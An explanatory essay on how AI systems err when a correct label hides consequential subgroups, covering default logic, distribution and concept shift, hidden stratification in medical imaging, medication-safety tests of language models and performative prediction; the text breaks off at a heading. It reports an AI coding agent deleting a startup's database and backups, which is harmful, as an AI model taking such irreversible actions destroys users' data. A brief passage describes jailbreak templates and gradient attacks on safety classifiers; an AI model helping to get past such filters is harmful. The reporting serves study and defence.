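# When a Familiar Category Has Unfamiliar Consequences: Errors by AI Systems and How to Prevent Them

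## What it means for a label to be right and its implications wrong

An AI system that acts in the world usually classifies things, such as a file as temporary, a scan as pneumonia or a message as spam, and then does what has tended to work for that category. Errors often come from misclassification, but a system can also classify something correctly and still do damage, because members of a category can differ in ways that the label leaves out and that change the result of the action. Machine-learning researchers study such failures under headings like distribution shift and concept drift. Logicians encountered the problem earlier, in generalisations that have exceptions.

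Suppose a company's cloud storage is managed by an agent, a program in which an AI model carries out tasks on its own. Engineers create storage volumes for short jobs and tag them "temporary", and the agent deletes volumes with that tag when the job ends. This works for months. Then an engineer puts a customer database on one of these volumes. The tag is still accurate, since the company created the volume for a short job and plans to delete it. The agent reads the tag correctly and deletes the volume, along with the customer records.

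### Three different errors

An investigator could suspect any of three faults here, and can quickly tell them apart by asking what a careful person would have done with the tag.

If that person would have changed it, the agent was working from the wrong category. *Addressing Hidden Stratification* (Sohoni, Dunnmon and colleagues, 2020) describes how an imaging model that separates benign from abnormal scans can do well on average and still consistently call one rare, critical disease "benign". The training data do not mark the disease as a subgroup (the "hidden stratification" of the title), so the average score conceals the failure. In this case, though, the label itself is false, and a better classifier would fix it.

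Sometimes no available label fits. *Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2026), an introduction to measuring how unsure a neural network is, mentions new classes that appear after training, which the model has not learned. A classifier with a fixed list of labels must assign one of them to an example from a new class, and any label it assigns will be wrong. To avoid this error, the classifier needs a way to answer "none of these".

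In the storage case, the careful person would not have changed the tag. The category was correct, but it was wrong to infer from it that deleting the volume would do no harm. A more accurate classifier would not have prevented the deletion, and neither would one that could answer "none of these".

This error is distinct from choosing the wrong category. If "temporary" meant "safe to delete", the volume would have been mislabelled, but the tag would be of little use to the agent, which would need to know whether deletion was safe before applying it. Somebody would also have to list everything that makes a temporary volume unsafe to delete, much as logicians tried to list the exceptions to the rule that birds fly.

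### Birds fly, and a penguin is a bird

Raymond Reiter's *On Reasoning by Default* (1978) describes the difficulty. Most people would accept that birds fly, that penguins are birds and that penguins do not fly. If the first is treated as a strict rule, "every bird flies", the three contradict one another as soon as a single penguin exists. Rewriting the rule to say that every bird flies unless it is a penguin, an ostrich or another exception removes the contradiction, but makes the rule hardly ever usable. A reasoner told only that Tweety is a bird could not conclude that she flies without proving that she is neither a penguin nor an ostrich, and it has no information from which to prove either.

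Reiter's solution was a default rule that lets us conclude that Tweety flies if she is a bird and nothing we know shows her to be an exception. With such rules, a new fact can undo an old conclusion. If we learn that Tweety is a penguin, we have to withdraw the conclusion that she flies, although she is still a bird. In strict deduction, whatever follows from a set of premises still follows when we add more. Logicians call this property monotonicity, and logic that lacks it, such as Reiter's, is called "non-monotonic logic". When we withdraw a conclusion, we also have to abandon the plans built on it. Reiter imagines a travel consultant that assumes a client is starting from Palo Alto, plans the whole trip, and then learns that the client is in Los Angeles.

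Two defaults now apply to Tweety, one for birds and one for penguins. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Non-monotonic Logic* (2001) describes the usual way to settle the conflict, the Specificity Principle, by which the rule for the narrower category overrides the rule for the broader one. The principle doesn't settle how far the exception spreads. A penguin presumably still has wings, so a logic that blocks that inference is too restrictive. One proposal reported in the encyclopedia uses causal connection to decide which inferences to drop. Strong forelimb muscles go with flying, so we should stop inferring that a penguin has them once we know it can't fly. The same question arises for a temporary volume that holds live data. We can no longer infer that deleting it is harmless, but we can still infer that it was set up for a short job.

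A list of exceptions is also never complete, because there are always some that nobody has thought of yet. John McCarthy called this the qualification problem in *A Bird Can Fly* (1982). For the rule that birds can fly, his draft replaces the list with a single condition, that nothing prevents the bird from flying, and assumes the condition holds unless there is information to the contrary. This approach handles an exception only if the reasoner receives information about it.

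McCarthy also noticed that a generalisation can either report a frequency, roughly "most birds fly", or serve as a convention of communication. *Applications of Circumscription to Formalizing Common Sense Knowledge* (McCarthy, 1984) illustrates the convention with a bird cage. A builder who leaves off the top cannot demand payment by pointing out that the customer never said the bird could fly. But a customer who wanted the cage for a penguin cannot complain that the top was a waste of money, because anyone who knows of a relevant exception has to mention it. The convention would hold even if most birds were flightless. A "temporary" tag can work this way in a small team where everyone knows that an agent acts on it, and an unmarked exception is then the fault of the engineer who kept quiet. Where nobody has agreed to mention exceptions, the lack of a warning is very little evidence about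 the volume, and the agent can rely only on the frequencies.

The wording of a generalisation does not show those frequencies. Linguists call sentences like "birds fly" generics, and Kirkpatrick and Sterken (2025), in *Generics and Default Reasoning in Large Language Models*, point out that their truth does not depend on whether most members of the group fit the description. "Canadians are right-handed" is false although most Canadians are, while "pit bulls attack children" can be accepted as true because a few dogs do. They also gave 28 language models, mostly from 2023 and 2024 and well behind today's, a set of default-reasoning problems that included Tweety the penguin. The best model got about 96% right, but the models had trouble telling a default from a strict rule. For the simplest pattern (cats are cute, Chuck is a cat), they averaged 80% when asked whether one could reasonably infer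 that Chuck is cute, but 25% when asked whether this followed deductively, which it does not. Some may have read "cats" as "all cats", though Kirkpatrick and Sterken allow that some may just have tended to answer yes.

### How much harm to expect

An agent deciding whether to delete a volume needs numbers. Let *c* be the category, *a* the action and *H* the harm that results. Divide the category into subgroups *s*, each holding the cases that share the same relevant properties, meaning features that are no part of the category's definition but change what the action does. The expected harm of the action is then an average over subgroups:

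E[H | c, a] = Σₛ P(s | c) × E[H | c, s, a]

P(s | c) is the share of the category that belongs to subgroup *s*, and E[H | c, s, a] is the average harm of the action within that subgroup. (The formula assumes that the agent picks its targets by category alone. An agent that somehow picked out the live volumes more often would face different shares.)

Suppose deleting a temporary volume is worth +5 in saved storage fees if the volume is disposable, and −1,000 if it also holds live data. If 0.1% of temporary volumes hold live data, a deletion is worth 0.999 × 5 − 0.001 × 1,000 = 3.995 on average, and the agent is right to make deletions routine. If the share is 5%, a deletion is worth 0.95 × 5 − 0.05 × 1,000 = −45.25. The label "temporary" is correct in both cases. The break-even point is one live volume in 201, or about 0.5%. Accuracy is a poor guide to whether deletions should be routine,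 because at 5% the inference that a temporary volume can be deleted is still correct 95 times in 100, even though the average deletion does harm.

An agent that has learned only the category's average can make four kinds of error, each corresponding to a part of the formula.

The shares can change. That is the move from 0.1% to 5%, and no volume of either kind behaves any differently from before.

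The harm within a subgroup can change while the subgroup's share stays the same. Suppose we valued deleting live data at −1,000, assuming that a backup existed elsewhere. If the backups are on the same volume as the live data, as TechSpot's *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database (and its backups)* reports they were at the company PocketOS, the loss might be 10,000. A deletion would then be worth −5.005 on average, even if only one volume in a thousand held live data.

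A new setting can contain a subgroup that was absent from training. For example, a court might order the company to preserve certain records, some of which are on temporary volumes. This subgroup's old share was zero, so reweighting past deletions can't produce an estimate of the harm. *Adapting to Latent Subgroup Shifts via Concepts and Proxies* (Alabdulmohsin, Chiou and colleagues, 2022) describes a method with the same limit. The method corrects for changed shares by multiplying each subgroup's weight by the ratio of its new share to its old one. It has to assume that every subgroup in the new setting had some share in the old, because otherwise the ratio would divide by zero.

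Finally, the agent may be able to observe the property and ignore it. Suppose a log shows which volumes a running program has written to in the past hour, and that this identifies the live ones perfectly. An agent that reads the log and spares those volumes earns 0.95 × 5 = 4.75 per temporary volume in the bad case, against a loss of 45.25 for one that goes by the tag. It also does better in the good case, 4.995 against 3.995, so here the error costs something even when nothing has changed since training. This is the mistake of knowing that Tweety is a penguin and expecting her to fly. (Reading logs takes time and money too, and whether a check is worth its cost is a separate decision.)

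### The names of the shifts

Three of these routes involve a difference between the cases a system was trained on and the cases it is now used on. Statisticians describe the first set by a training distribution, p, and the second by a deployment distribution, q. Each gives the probability of every combination of an input *x*, which the system observes, and an outcome *y*, which it tries to predict. *Adjusted Count Quantification Learning on Graphs* (2025) distinguishes three pure ways q can differ from p.

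| Shift | What changes | What stays the same | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covariate shift | The inputs, p(x) | The outcome for a given input, p(y given x) | A vision model trained on daytime images goes to work at night |
| Label shift | How common each outcome is, p(y) | The inputs for a given outcome, p(x given y) | A disease spreads, but its symptoms are the same |
| Concept shift | The outcome for a given input, p(y given x) | The inputs, p(x) | A newspaper in another town sorts the same stories differently into local and world news |

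The disease and newspaper examples come from that work, and the night-time camera example comes from *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025). The "label" in "label shift" is the outcome *y*, which for the storage agent would be whether a deletion loses data. The "temporary" tag is part of the input.

Sources use these terms inconsistently. *Uncertainty in Machine Learning* counts the arrival of a new class as a shift in the inputs, while *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* uses it as an example of label shift. *Learning under Concept Drift* (2020), a review of the field, defines "concept drift" even more broadly, as any change over time in the joint distribution of inputs and outcomes. For the storage agent, it is more useful to define concept drift narrowly, as a change in p(y given x), the relation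 between what a system observes and the outcome it predicts.

### When a change of mix looks like a change of meaning

Even under the narrow definition, the same events can count as concept drift or covariate shift, depending on what the system observes. Suppose the company's records show only each volume's tag and whether deleting it lost any data. Early on, one deletion in 1,000 loses data. Later, one in 20 does. The tag is still "temporary", but data loss is fifty times as common, so this is concept drift. Now add a column showing whether each volume was in active use. As before, deleting a volume in use destroys data and deleting a disposable one does no harm. The only change is that volumes in use are more common, which is covariate shift.

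Alabdulmohsin and colleagues call this a latent subgroup shift: the shares of some unrecorded subgroup change, and everything within each subgroup stays as it was. Their running example is a model trained on one hospital's patients and moved to another hospital whose patients differ in income and background. Writing *u* for the unrecorded subgroup, the relation in the new hospital is

q(y | x) = Σᵤ p(y | x, u) × q(u | x)

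This is the expected-harm formula with a probability in place of the harm. The first factor carries over from the old hospital, and only the weights are new. Alabdulmohsin and colleagues show that if someone mistakes the change for covariate shift and keeps using the old p(y | x), the prediction is off by the sum of p(y | x, u) × [p(u | x) − q(u | x)]. More data from the old hospital will not reduce this error. For the storage agent, if data loss is certain on live volumes and impossible on disposable ones, the error is 4.9 percentage points, which accounts for the entire drop in expected value from +3.995 to −45.25.

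A change in an unrecorded property can be harder to recognize when the property affects the inputs as well as the outcome. *When Shift Happens* (Reddy, Rubio-Madrigal and colleagues, 2025) shows that one change in such a hidden variable can produce covariate, label and concept shift at once, even though the distribution of inputs and outcomes stays the same for any fixed value of the variable. The paper's simulation has several environments that differ in the average level of a hidden variable. Within each environment, the outcome rises with the input, but a model fitted to the pooled data learns that the outcome falls as the input rises. This is an instance of Simpson's paradox, in which a trend that holds inside every group reverses when the groups are merged.

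If the losses are the same, it may not matter much which description is right for a decision about the whole category. *Concept Drift from a Causal Perspective* (Barboza, Barddal and colleagues, 2026) gives a medical example in which severely ill patients are both more likely to get a treatment and less likely to recover. When the share of severe cases changes, the treatment's effect at any given severity stays the same, but its actual average effect over all patients can change because the average uses the new shares. A rule of treating everyone, or of deleting everything tagged "temporary", can therefore go from good to bad even if treatment or deletion works exactly as before.

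The right repair depends on whether the mix of subgroups has changed or the effect itself has. If only the mix has changed, what the system learned about each subgroup still holds, and it needs to find out which subgroup it is facing. If the effect has changed, that knowledge is out of date. Barboza and colleagues note that when severity goes unrecorded, observational data alone cannot establish that the treatment's effect has stayed the same. If recoveries fall among a hospital's treated patients, the patients may be sicker than before or may have become resistant to the drug, and records of treatment and recovery could look the same in either case.

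## Subpopulation shift: the mix inside a category changes

Subpopulation shift is a change in the shares of a category's subgroups between training and use. Suppose a model is correct on 98% of cases in a subgroup that makes up 90% of its category in training, and on 60% of the remaining cases. Its overall accuracy is 0.9 × 98% + 0.1 × 60% = 94.2%. If the two subgroups are equally common in use, overall accuracy falls to 0.5 × 98% + 0.5 × 60% = 79%, even though accuracy within each subgroup hasn't changed.

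Training often creates the gap. Developers usually fit a model by minimising its average error over the training examples, so a subgroup with 10% of the examples has 10% of the weight. Suppose a second model scores 95% on the common subgroup and 85% on the rare one, for an average of 94.0%. The first model scores 98% and 60%, but its average is 94.2% because its 3-point lead on the common subgroup outweighs its 25-point deficit on the rare one. With equal shares, the second model would average 90% and the first 79%. The second has the higher average once the rare subgroup exceeds about 10.7% of cases, so even a slight shift makes the first model the wrong choice.

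A model with enough capacity and data might do well on both subgroups without a trade-off. But a rare subgroup also gives the model fewer examples to learn from, so the model can do poorly on that subgroup even where no trade-off exists.

Researchers therefore often report worst-group accuracy, which is 60% for the first model. Its overall accuracy can't fall below that for any mix of these two subgroups, so minimising the worst subgroup's error also minimises the error on the least favourable mix. In *Change is Hard*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2023) tested several rules for deciding when to stop training. Across six datasets, stopping at the highest overall accuracy left worst-group accuracy an average of 15 points lower than stopping when worst-group accuracy was highest.

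### Four types of shift

Yang and colleagues treat an input *x* as a set of core features, which determine the label *y*, plus attributes *a*, such as the background of a photograph. Bayes' theorem then splits the model's prediction into three factors:

P(y | x) = [P(x_core | y) / P(x_core)] × [P(a | y, x_core) / P(a | x_core)] × P(y)

The first factor is the evidence from the core features, which is assumed to be the same in training and in use. The second is what the attributes seem to add, and the third is how common the label is. Skewed training data can distort the second and third factors or lack examples of some attribute, which gives four basic types of shift. Real datasets often combine several.

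| Type | What is wrong with the training data | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Spurious correlation | An attribute goes with one label, but won't in use | Most waterbirds appear against water, so a model takes water as evidence of a waterbird |
| Attribute imbalance | One attribute is much rarer than another, whatever the label | A skin-cancer model gets few photographs of dark skin |
| Class imbalance | One label is much rarer than another | A model predicts deaths from clinical notes, and most patients survive |
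| Attribute generalisation | An attribute is missing altogether | A model has had only poodles and terriers as examples of dogs, and meets a Dalmatian |

The waterbird example comes from Waterbirds, a standard test made by pasting birds onto backgrounds of land or water. Its smallest subgroup, waterbirds on land, has 56 of the 4,795 training images. Yang and colleagues trained over 10,000 models with 20 algorithms on 12 datasets. On Waterbirds, ordinary training gave 69.1% accuracy on the worst-performing subgroup. The specialised algorithms improved on ordinary training for spurious correlation and class imbalance, but did little for attribute imbalance and nothing for attribute generalisation.

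Waterbirds has become much easier. *Birds of a Feather Flock Together* (2026) reports that one such algorithm, applied to CLIP (a model trained on images paired with text), achieved 88.9% accuracy on the worst group and 92.9% on average.

Worst-group accuracy is an incomplete target, though. Yang and colleagues found that models with higher worst-group accuracy tended to have lower worst-case precision, where precision is the share of a model's positive predictions that are correct. A scan-reading model tuned to miss fewer patients in its worst subgroup may therefore raise more false alarms.

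### Hidden subgroups in medical images

Computing a worst-group score requires knowing the groups. In 2019, Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues tried three ways of finding subgroups that a dataset's labels leave out (*Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging*). They reported relative performance differences of over 20% on clinically important subgroups.

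The first way, schema completion, is to list the subgroups in advance and label the test cases by subgroup. The researchers began with CIFAR-100, which has 60,000 small photographs in 20 broad classes, each with five subclasses. A model trained only on the broad labels did over 30 points worse on some subclasses than on the broad class as a whole. When the researchers removed three quarters of the dolphins from the training data, accuracy on dolphins fell from 78% to 64%, while accuracy on the broad class that contains them fell only 4 points.

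A model found 98.1% of all fractures on hip X-rays, but only 91.1% of those in one uncommon location and 90.0% of the subtle ones.

A model can do worse on a common subgroup than on a rarer one. MURA is a set of bone and joint X-rays that radiologists marked as normal or abnormal. A model scored 0.91 on it overall, where the score is the chance that the model ranks an abnormal image above a normal one (0.5 is guessing). It scored 0.98 on images with implanted metal but only 0.76 on those with degenerative joint disease, even though degenerative disease was far more common, at 43% of abnormal cases compared with 11% for metal. Degenerative disease is harder to see on an X-ray, and the radiologists caught only 60% of it in the original labels. Adding more cases with equally poor labels might not have helped.

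Their best-known result came from error auditing, in which an expert looks for patterns in a model's mistakes. A radiologist reviewed how a published chest X-ray model detected pneumothorax, in which air outside the lung makes it collapse. The cases the model missed often had no chest drain, the tube that doctors insert to treat the condition. The model scored 0.87 overall, but 0.94 on cases with a drain and 0.77 on those without. Since 80% of the pneumothorax cases in the test set had drains, the overall score mostly reflected patients whom doctors had already found and treated.

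This does not prove that the model relied on the drain, because untreated cases are often small and radiologists miss them too, as Oakden-Rayner and colleagues acknowledge. In *Feature Quality and Adaptability of Medical Foundation Models*, Li, Dapamede and colleagues (2025) controlled for size by comparing small pneumothoraces with and without a drain. They tested eight newer models, six of them trained on medical images, and concluded that the models still used drains as a shortcut.

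The third way is to have a program group the test cases by the features the model has extracted, then compare error rates between groups. This worked well on the chest X-rays, where drains appeared in 84% of the pneumothorax cases in the low-error group and 17% of those in the high-error group. It found little on MURA. All three audits can miss subgroups. A list omits whatever its author didn't think of, an expert can overlook a rare pattern, and a program can separate only subgroups that differ in the model's features.

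### Building a shift on purpose

In a hospital archive, subgroups differ in many ways at once, which makes it hard to say what caused a drop in performance. In *BREEDS*, Santurkar, Tsipras and Madry (2021) built shifts whose makeup they controlled. They started from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs whose classes are arranged in a hierarchy by word meaning. That hierarchy groups umbrellas with roofs as "coverings", so they rearranged it by appearance. They used the categories at one level of the new hierarchy, such as "bear" or "fruit", as the labels to predict, and the original ImageNet classes beneath each category as its subgroups. They then split each category's subgroups at random into two halves, trained models on one half and tested them on the other.

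The labels are therefore the same in training and testing, but every subgroup in the test is new. Because all the images come from one collection, differences in how people gathered them are unlikely to explain a drop in accuracy.

Santurkar and colleagues also checked that the task was fair by asking people to sort images of the new subgroups into unnamed groups of training images. People did only slightly worse than on familiar subgroups. *BREEDS* (2020), the preprint, reports that models' accuracy fell by more than 30% in most cases. The best model was more accurate than people on familiar subgroups but less accurate on new ones. Retraining only its last layer on the new subgroups recovered part of the lost accuracy, so the model had already extracted some of the features it needed but had not connected them to the right label.

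### Newer models

Much larger models, trained on far more varied data, can also do worse on rare cases. Mayer, Kalinowski and colleagues (2025), in *6 Fingers, 1 Kidney*, tested 25 models that take both images and text, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. They asked simple questions, such as how many kidneys a scan shows. Half of the 200 images showed typical anatomy and half showed rare variants. The models averaged 71% accuracy on the typical images and 28% on the rare ones. Three medical students scored 91% and 83% respectively.

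The errors suggest that the models were answering based on what is usual. When a patient's two kidneys had fused into one, the models answered "two" in 96% of cases. Model size made little difference on rare images. In one family, going from 2 billion to 235 billion parameters raised accuracy from 71% to 78% on typical images, but only from 25.0% to 25.9% on rare ones. Warning the models that an image might show a rare variant raised accuracy by 4 to 14 points for most of those tested. The leading models in this test date from 2025, and current ones may do better.

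GPT-5 scored 79.9% on typical images and 43.9% on rare ones, but ordinary testing would barely detect this gap. About one person in 500 has a horseshoe kidney, the most common form of fused kidney. If rare variants made up one scan in 500, the 36-point gap would lower the overall score by 0.07 points.

The cause of a gap is easy to misjudge. CLIP models do badly on tests that show animals in unusual surroundings, and these errors were first attributed to the background. *Concept Regions Matter* (2025) re-examined the tests and attributed the errors mainly to viewpoint, scale and confusion between similar animals.

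For medical images, searching for hidden subgroups still reveals larger gaps in performance than dividing patients by standard records. In *Detection and Validation of Hidden Subgroup Disparities in Clinical AI*, Bissoto, Hoang and colleagues (2026) trained a model to detect enlarged hearts, using a dataset of 223,228 chest X-rays. When they divided patients by recorded properties such as age, sex and race, the share of enlarged hearts that the model found ranged from 39% to 60% across subgroups. When a program formed the subgroups, the share ranged from 10% to 98%.

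Some of that wider range comes from the method itself, because the program grouped images partly by the model's own predictions. In one subgroup the model labeled nearly every image positive, so it found 98% of enlarged hearts but correctly cleared only 2% of healthy ones. The subgroup at the other extreme, where the model found only one enlarged heart in ten, is more informative because it contained a high proportion of heavy men. A hospital could send such patients to a specialist.

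Language models show a similar pattern when they predict people's opinions. *From Fallback to Frontline* (2026) had a 120-billion-parameter model predict how different demographic groups would rate the same material. The model's error rose steadily as the groups became more specific, for example from college-educated people to college-educated Black women. It was also generally higher for less common racial groups.

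### Missing the subgroup, or treating it wrongly

The pneumothorax model failed to recognize the condition in many untreated patients. But even if it had correctly labeled every pneumothorax, with or without a drain, a hospital that used the labels to decide whom to see first would still have ranked patients who were already safe alongside patients whose lives were in danger.

Benchmarks for subpopulation shift test only recognition. A model should label both Dalmatians and poodles as dogs, and a gull as a waterbird wherever it stands. Because the correct answer is the same for every subgroup, a model does best by ignoring the property that separates them. The storage agent's mistake is to ignore such a property, and only a test in which the property changes the correct answer would expose it.

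*Evaluating Counterfactual Sensitivity to Patient Information in Medication-Safety Reasoning* (Hou, Liu and colleagues, 2026) builds such a test from prescribing rules. One rule is to reduce an older patient's dose of the painkiller tramadol if a measure of kidney function is below 30, so a patient at 52 doesn't need the reduction. One model noted the 52 and identified "none of the above" as the correct answer, but then chose tramadol.

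They tested 28 language models. Average accuracy was 63.6% on questions about a fixed case and 45.1% on questions where a changed detail determined whether a rule applied. Many of the questions with a changed detail came in linked pairs, and the models answered both questions in a pair correctly only 20% of the time. The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, did so 48.3% of the time.

Most models were better at applying a warning than at withdrawing one, with averages of 57.7% and 37.1%. When they wrongly kept a warning, they mentioned the changed detail in 85.6% of answers, so they had the information but didn't act on it. Hou and colleagues attribute this to a specific difficulty with withdrawing warnings, but the question format may be partly responsible. Withdrawing a warning often meant choosing "none of the above", and models are bad at that in general. *A Real-World Evaluation of LLM Medication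 Safety Reviews in NHS Primary Care* (Normand, Borsi and colleagues, 2025) cites an experiment with medical exam questions in which making that option the correct answer cut scores, for example from 85% to 60%.

Sometimes the property calls for a check before the usual treatment. Labetalol is a first-line drug for pre-eclampsia, a dangerous rise in blood pressure during pregnancy, but it can constrict the airways of a patient with asthma. In *A rubric-based controlled comparison of frontier language models* (2026), three models gave advice on a patient with both conditions, and none of their answers included asthma as a reason against using the drug. Doctors do sometimes give labetalol to such patients, so ruling it out entirely would also have been wrong. A good answer would have recommended first finding out how severe the asthma was.

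Real patient records show the same kind of error. Normand and colleagues had a language model review the medication of 277 patients in England, and a clinician graded its output. The model flagged every patient who had a problem, but its full answer, including what to do, was correct for only 46.9% of patients. The clinician could see the model's answers while grading, which probably made the results look better than they were. Of 178 failures, 25 were errors of fact, and 49 came from applying a standard guideline without adjusting it to the patient. One patient was a frail 80-year-old woman with heart failure who had stopped taking several heart drugs nine months earlier. The model recommended restarting all of them, which would follow the guidelines for a younger patient. It had no notes on what she wanted from her care, but her record showed that she was frail.

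## Concept drift: the consequences of a category change

Concept drift changes what an action does to at least some of a category's subgroups, whereas a change in the subgroups' shares alone does not. For example, once the storage company's backups sit on the same volumes as the live data, routine deletions do harm on average, even though live volumes are no more common than before.

### Real and virtual drift

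In *A Survey on Concept Drift Adaptation*, Gama, Žliobaitė and colleagues (2014) distinguish real drift, in which the outcome for a given input changes, from virtual drift, in which only the inputs change.

Gama and colleagues give the example of a program that picks out property news for someone looking for a flat. Articles about ordinary homes are relevant to this reader, and articles about holiday homes are not. A new editor may change the writing style, or a crisis may bring more articles about ordinary homes, but neither changes what the reader wants. Then the reader buys a home and starts planning a holiday, so articles about holiday homes become relevant and articles about ordinary homes stop being relevant. This is real drift, and as they point out, it doesn't show in the inputs, because the articles coming in look the same as before. The program can detect it only from the reader's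 reactions.

Real drift can be sudden, as when a company moves all its backups onto its live volumes overnight. It can be gradual, as when teams make the move one at a time and both arrangements exist for months. Barboza and colleagues describe incremental drift as a single arrangement changing a little at each step. For example, backups might run slightly less often each month, so each deletion destroys slightly more work.

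Drift can also recur. *Evolving Machine Learning in Non-Stationary Environments*, a 2025 survey, gives the example of fraud patterns that return every year with the Black Friday sales. Data from last November may then be a better guide than data from last month. A single odd event is not drift, and a system that adapts to one will probably get worse.

### When the world changes

A change in payment rules can alter what a diagnosis predicts. *Large-Scale Study of Temporal Shift in Health Insurance Claims* (Ji, Alaa and Sontag, 2023) used the records of over 1.6 million patients, mostly in Pennsylvania and New Jersey. One task was to predict whether a patient would have an inpatient consultation in the next three months. In 2019 the rate of these consultations among patients with heart failure fell from 7.5% to 1.8%. Ji and colleagues link the fall to the end of coverage for them at that time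 under Medicare, the US public insurance programme for older people.

The diagnosis of heart failure was no less accurate than before. But these patients had been about 14 times as likely as the average patient to have a consultation, and now they were about 5 times as likely. (The data are insurance claims, so some doctors may have gone on giving the same advice and billed for it differently.)

More data from before the change would not have helped. Suppose a hospital estimates the rate from *n* old patients. If the patients are independent of one another, the expected squared error of the estimate, measured against the new rate, is

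(p_old − p_new)² + p_old × (1 − p_old) / n

Adding more old patients shrinks only the second term. With ten million of them, the estimate would still be 5.7 points too high, and the hospital would have more confidence in it. Adding a few recent patients to the old data also helps little. If 100,000 old patients have the old rate and 1,000 new patients have the new rate, pooling them gives an estimate of 7.4%. The 1,000 new patients alone would give about 1.8%, with a standard error of 0.4 points.

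Under virtual drift, more old data can help. If a hospital starts to see more young people with heart failure, old records of young patients are what it needs.

The usual remedy for real drift is to retrain on new data. *Simulation of covariate and concept drift in machine learning hospital admission prediction* describes a model trained on emergency visits from 2016 and 2017, then run over the years 2018 to 2023. In the simulation, the model was right 83.0% of the time without retraining and 85.9% with retraining every six months. Retraining every three months did no better, at 85.7%.

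Another correction is to multiply each old prediction by the ratio of the new rate to the old one among similar patients. For heart failure, that ratio would be 1.8/7.5, or 0.24. This requires fewer new cases than a full retraining, but it works only under strong assumptions about what has stayed the same, and Ji and colleagues think those are unlikely to hold in healthcare.

Sometimes only the way results are recorded changes. Between 2017 and 2018, many laboratories in the same data switched to a new formula for kidney function, which had its own code. A 2017 model could correctly predict poor kidney function and still be marked wrong because the result now appeared under the new code. When Ji and colleagues merged the codes into one outcome, the 2017 model did about as well as a new one.

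### When people learn the rule

People who know what a system measures can change the measurements. *Dissecting Performative Prediction*, a 2026 survey, mentions customers who alter their finances to get a better credit score. Suppose 1,000 applicants have low card balances, and 2% of them default. Another 250 applicants, of whom 20% default, then move their card debts somewhere the lender doesn't check. The low-balance group now has 1,250 members and a default rate of 5.6%. The lender still reads every balance correctly, but a low balance is now weaker evidence that an applicant will repay.

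Someone who could see the hidden debts would describe this as a change in the mix of applicants. Not every adaptation makes the prediction less accurate, since an applicant who actually pays off a debt may become a safer borrower.

Attackers adapt to safety classifiers, the filters that check requests to a language model for harmful content. *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers* (2026) reports that standard jailbreak templates, which wrap a forbidden request in wording meant to get it past a filter, succeeded 1% of the time against classifiers fine-tuned for safety. An attack that kept revising the request succeeded 3.3% of the time, though with a reduced budget. So these filters held up well against simple adaptation. Attacks that use the classifier's gradients, which show an attacker how to change an input to lower its harm score, were the more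 serious threat. The tests did not cover several other kinds of attack.

### The asthma patients

*Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes a large US project in the mid-1990s that tested whether machine learning could predict which pneumonia patients would die. The aim was to admit high-risk patients to hospital and treat low-risk patients at home, where care is cheaper and, for them, safer.

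The most accurate models were neural networks. On one dataset, a network scored 0.86 at ranking patients who died above those who survived, while logistic regression, a simpler method that gives each input a weight, scored 0.77. The project also tried a less accurate system that learned readable rules, and one rule was that asthma lowers a patient's risk of dying from pneumonia.

Pneumonia patients with asthma did die less often than other pneumonia patients. Doctors regarded asthma as a serious danger in pneumonia and usually sent these patients straight to intensive care, which more than offset the added risk. Caruana's later account, AAAS's *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, adds that people with asthma probably pay more attention to their breathing and seek help sooner. A hospital that used the rule to decide whom to admit would have sent home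 patients whom intensive care was keeping alive.

Let *t* stand for the treatment a patient receives. Then

P(death | asthma) = Σₜ P(death | asthma, t) × P(t | asthma)

Suppose, with invented numbers, that 5% of asthmatics with pneumonia die if they get intensive care and 25% die if they don't. If 95% get it, 6% die overall, well below the 10.9% death rate among all patients in one of the project's datasets. If a hospital then trusts the model and gives intensive care to only 10% of these asthmatics, their death rate rises to 23%, although asthma and pneumonia are no more dangerous than before.

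To apply the expected-harm formula, the hospital needed to know the harm of sending these patients home, but the records showed the harm that followed intensive care. More records of the same kind would have helped very little, because few of these patients had gone without intensive care.

The project never tried the neural networks on real patients. Its researchers could have dealt with asthma by leaving asthmatics out of the training data, removing the asthma input or counting these patients as deaths. But they couldn't see what else a network had learned. If pregnant women also received aggressive care, for example, it might have learned that pregnancy lowers risk. The researchers chose logistic regression instead. It had also learned that asthma lowers risk, but they could correct that by changing one weight.

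Removing the asthma input from a network might not have been enough, because the network could have recovered some of the pattern from another input, wheezing.

For the 2015 paper, Caruana and colleagues reused one of the datasets, which covered 14,199 patients, to train a model that adds up a separate risk curve for each input and a few for pairs of inputs. It scored 0.857, slightly ahead of logistic regression at 0.843, and a doctor could inspect every curve. The asthma pattern appeared again. The model also rated patients with chronic lung disease or a history of chest pain as lower risk, which the original project hadn't noticed. Caruana and colleagues suspect the same cause, earlier and more aggressive care.

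An expert can delete such a curve or redraw it. Deleting the asthma curve stops the model from treating asthma as protective, but also keeps it from counting asthma as a danger. To redraw the curve, the expert has to estimate the size of the danger from medical knowledge or other data.

### Predictions that change what they predict

The asthmatics did well because doctors expected them to do badly. Research on performative prediction covers cases like this, in which a prediction influences the predicted outcome. *Performative Prediction* (2023), an overview of the field, traces the idea to work by Grunberg, Modigliani and Simon in the 1950s and the modern theory to a 2020 paper by Perdomo and colleagues. Ordinary machine learning looks for the model θ with the lowest average error on a fixed distribution of cases, D. In performative prediction, the distribution depends on the model, so it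 is written D(θ). For example, an app that names the fastest route can fill that route with traffic.

Retraining may then fail to produce stable predictions, because each model learns the death rate under the previous treatment, and the hospital changes the treatment in response to the prediction. Suppose a hospital gives intensive care to everyone whose predicted risk of death is above 10%, and 5% of asthmatics still die with intensive care and 25% without it. A model trained on the old records predicts about 6%, so the hospital sends asthmatics home and 25% die. A model retrained on those results predicts 25%, so they get intensive care and 5% die. The next model predicts 5%, and the hospital sends them home again.

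In *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, Perdomo (2025) proves that accurate predictions can always be found efficiently, no matter how they affect the outcome, but that they are often undesirable. In the hospital example, a model could predict a risk of death just over 10% for a random three quarters of asthmatics and just under 10% for the rest. Only the first group would then get intensive care. The predictions would be right on average, because 10% of all asthmatics would die, but giving everyone intensive care would halve the deaths.

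### How often the relation is what changed

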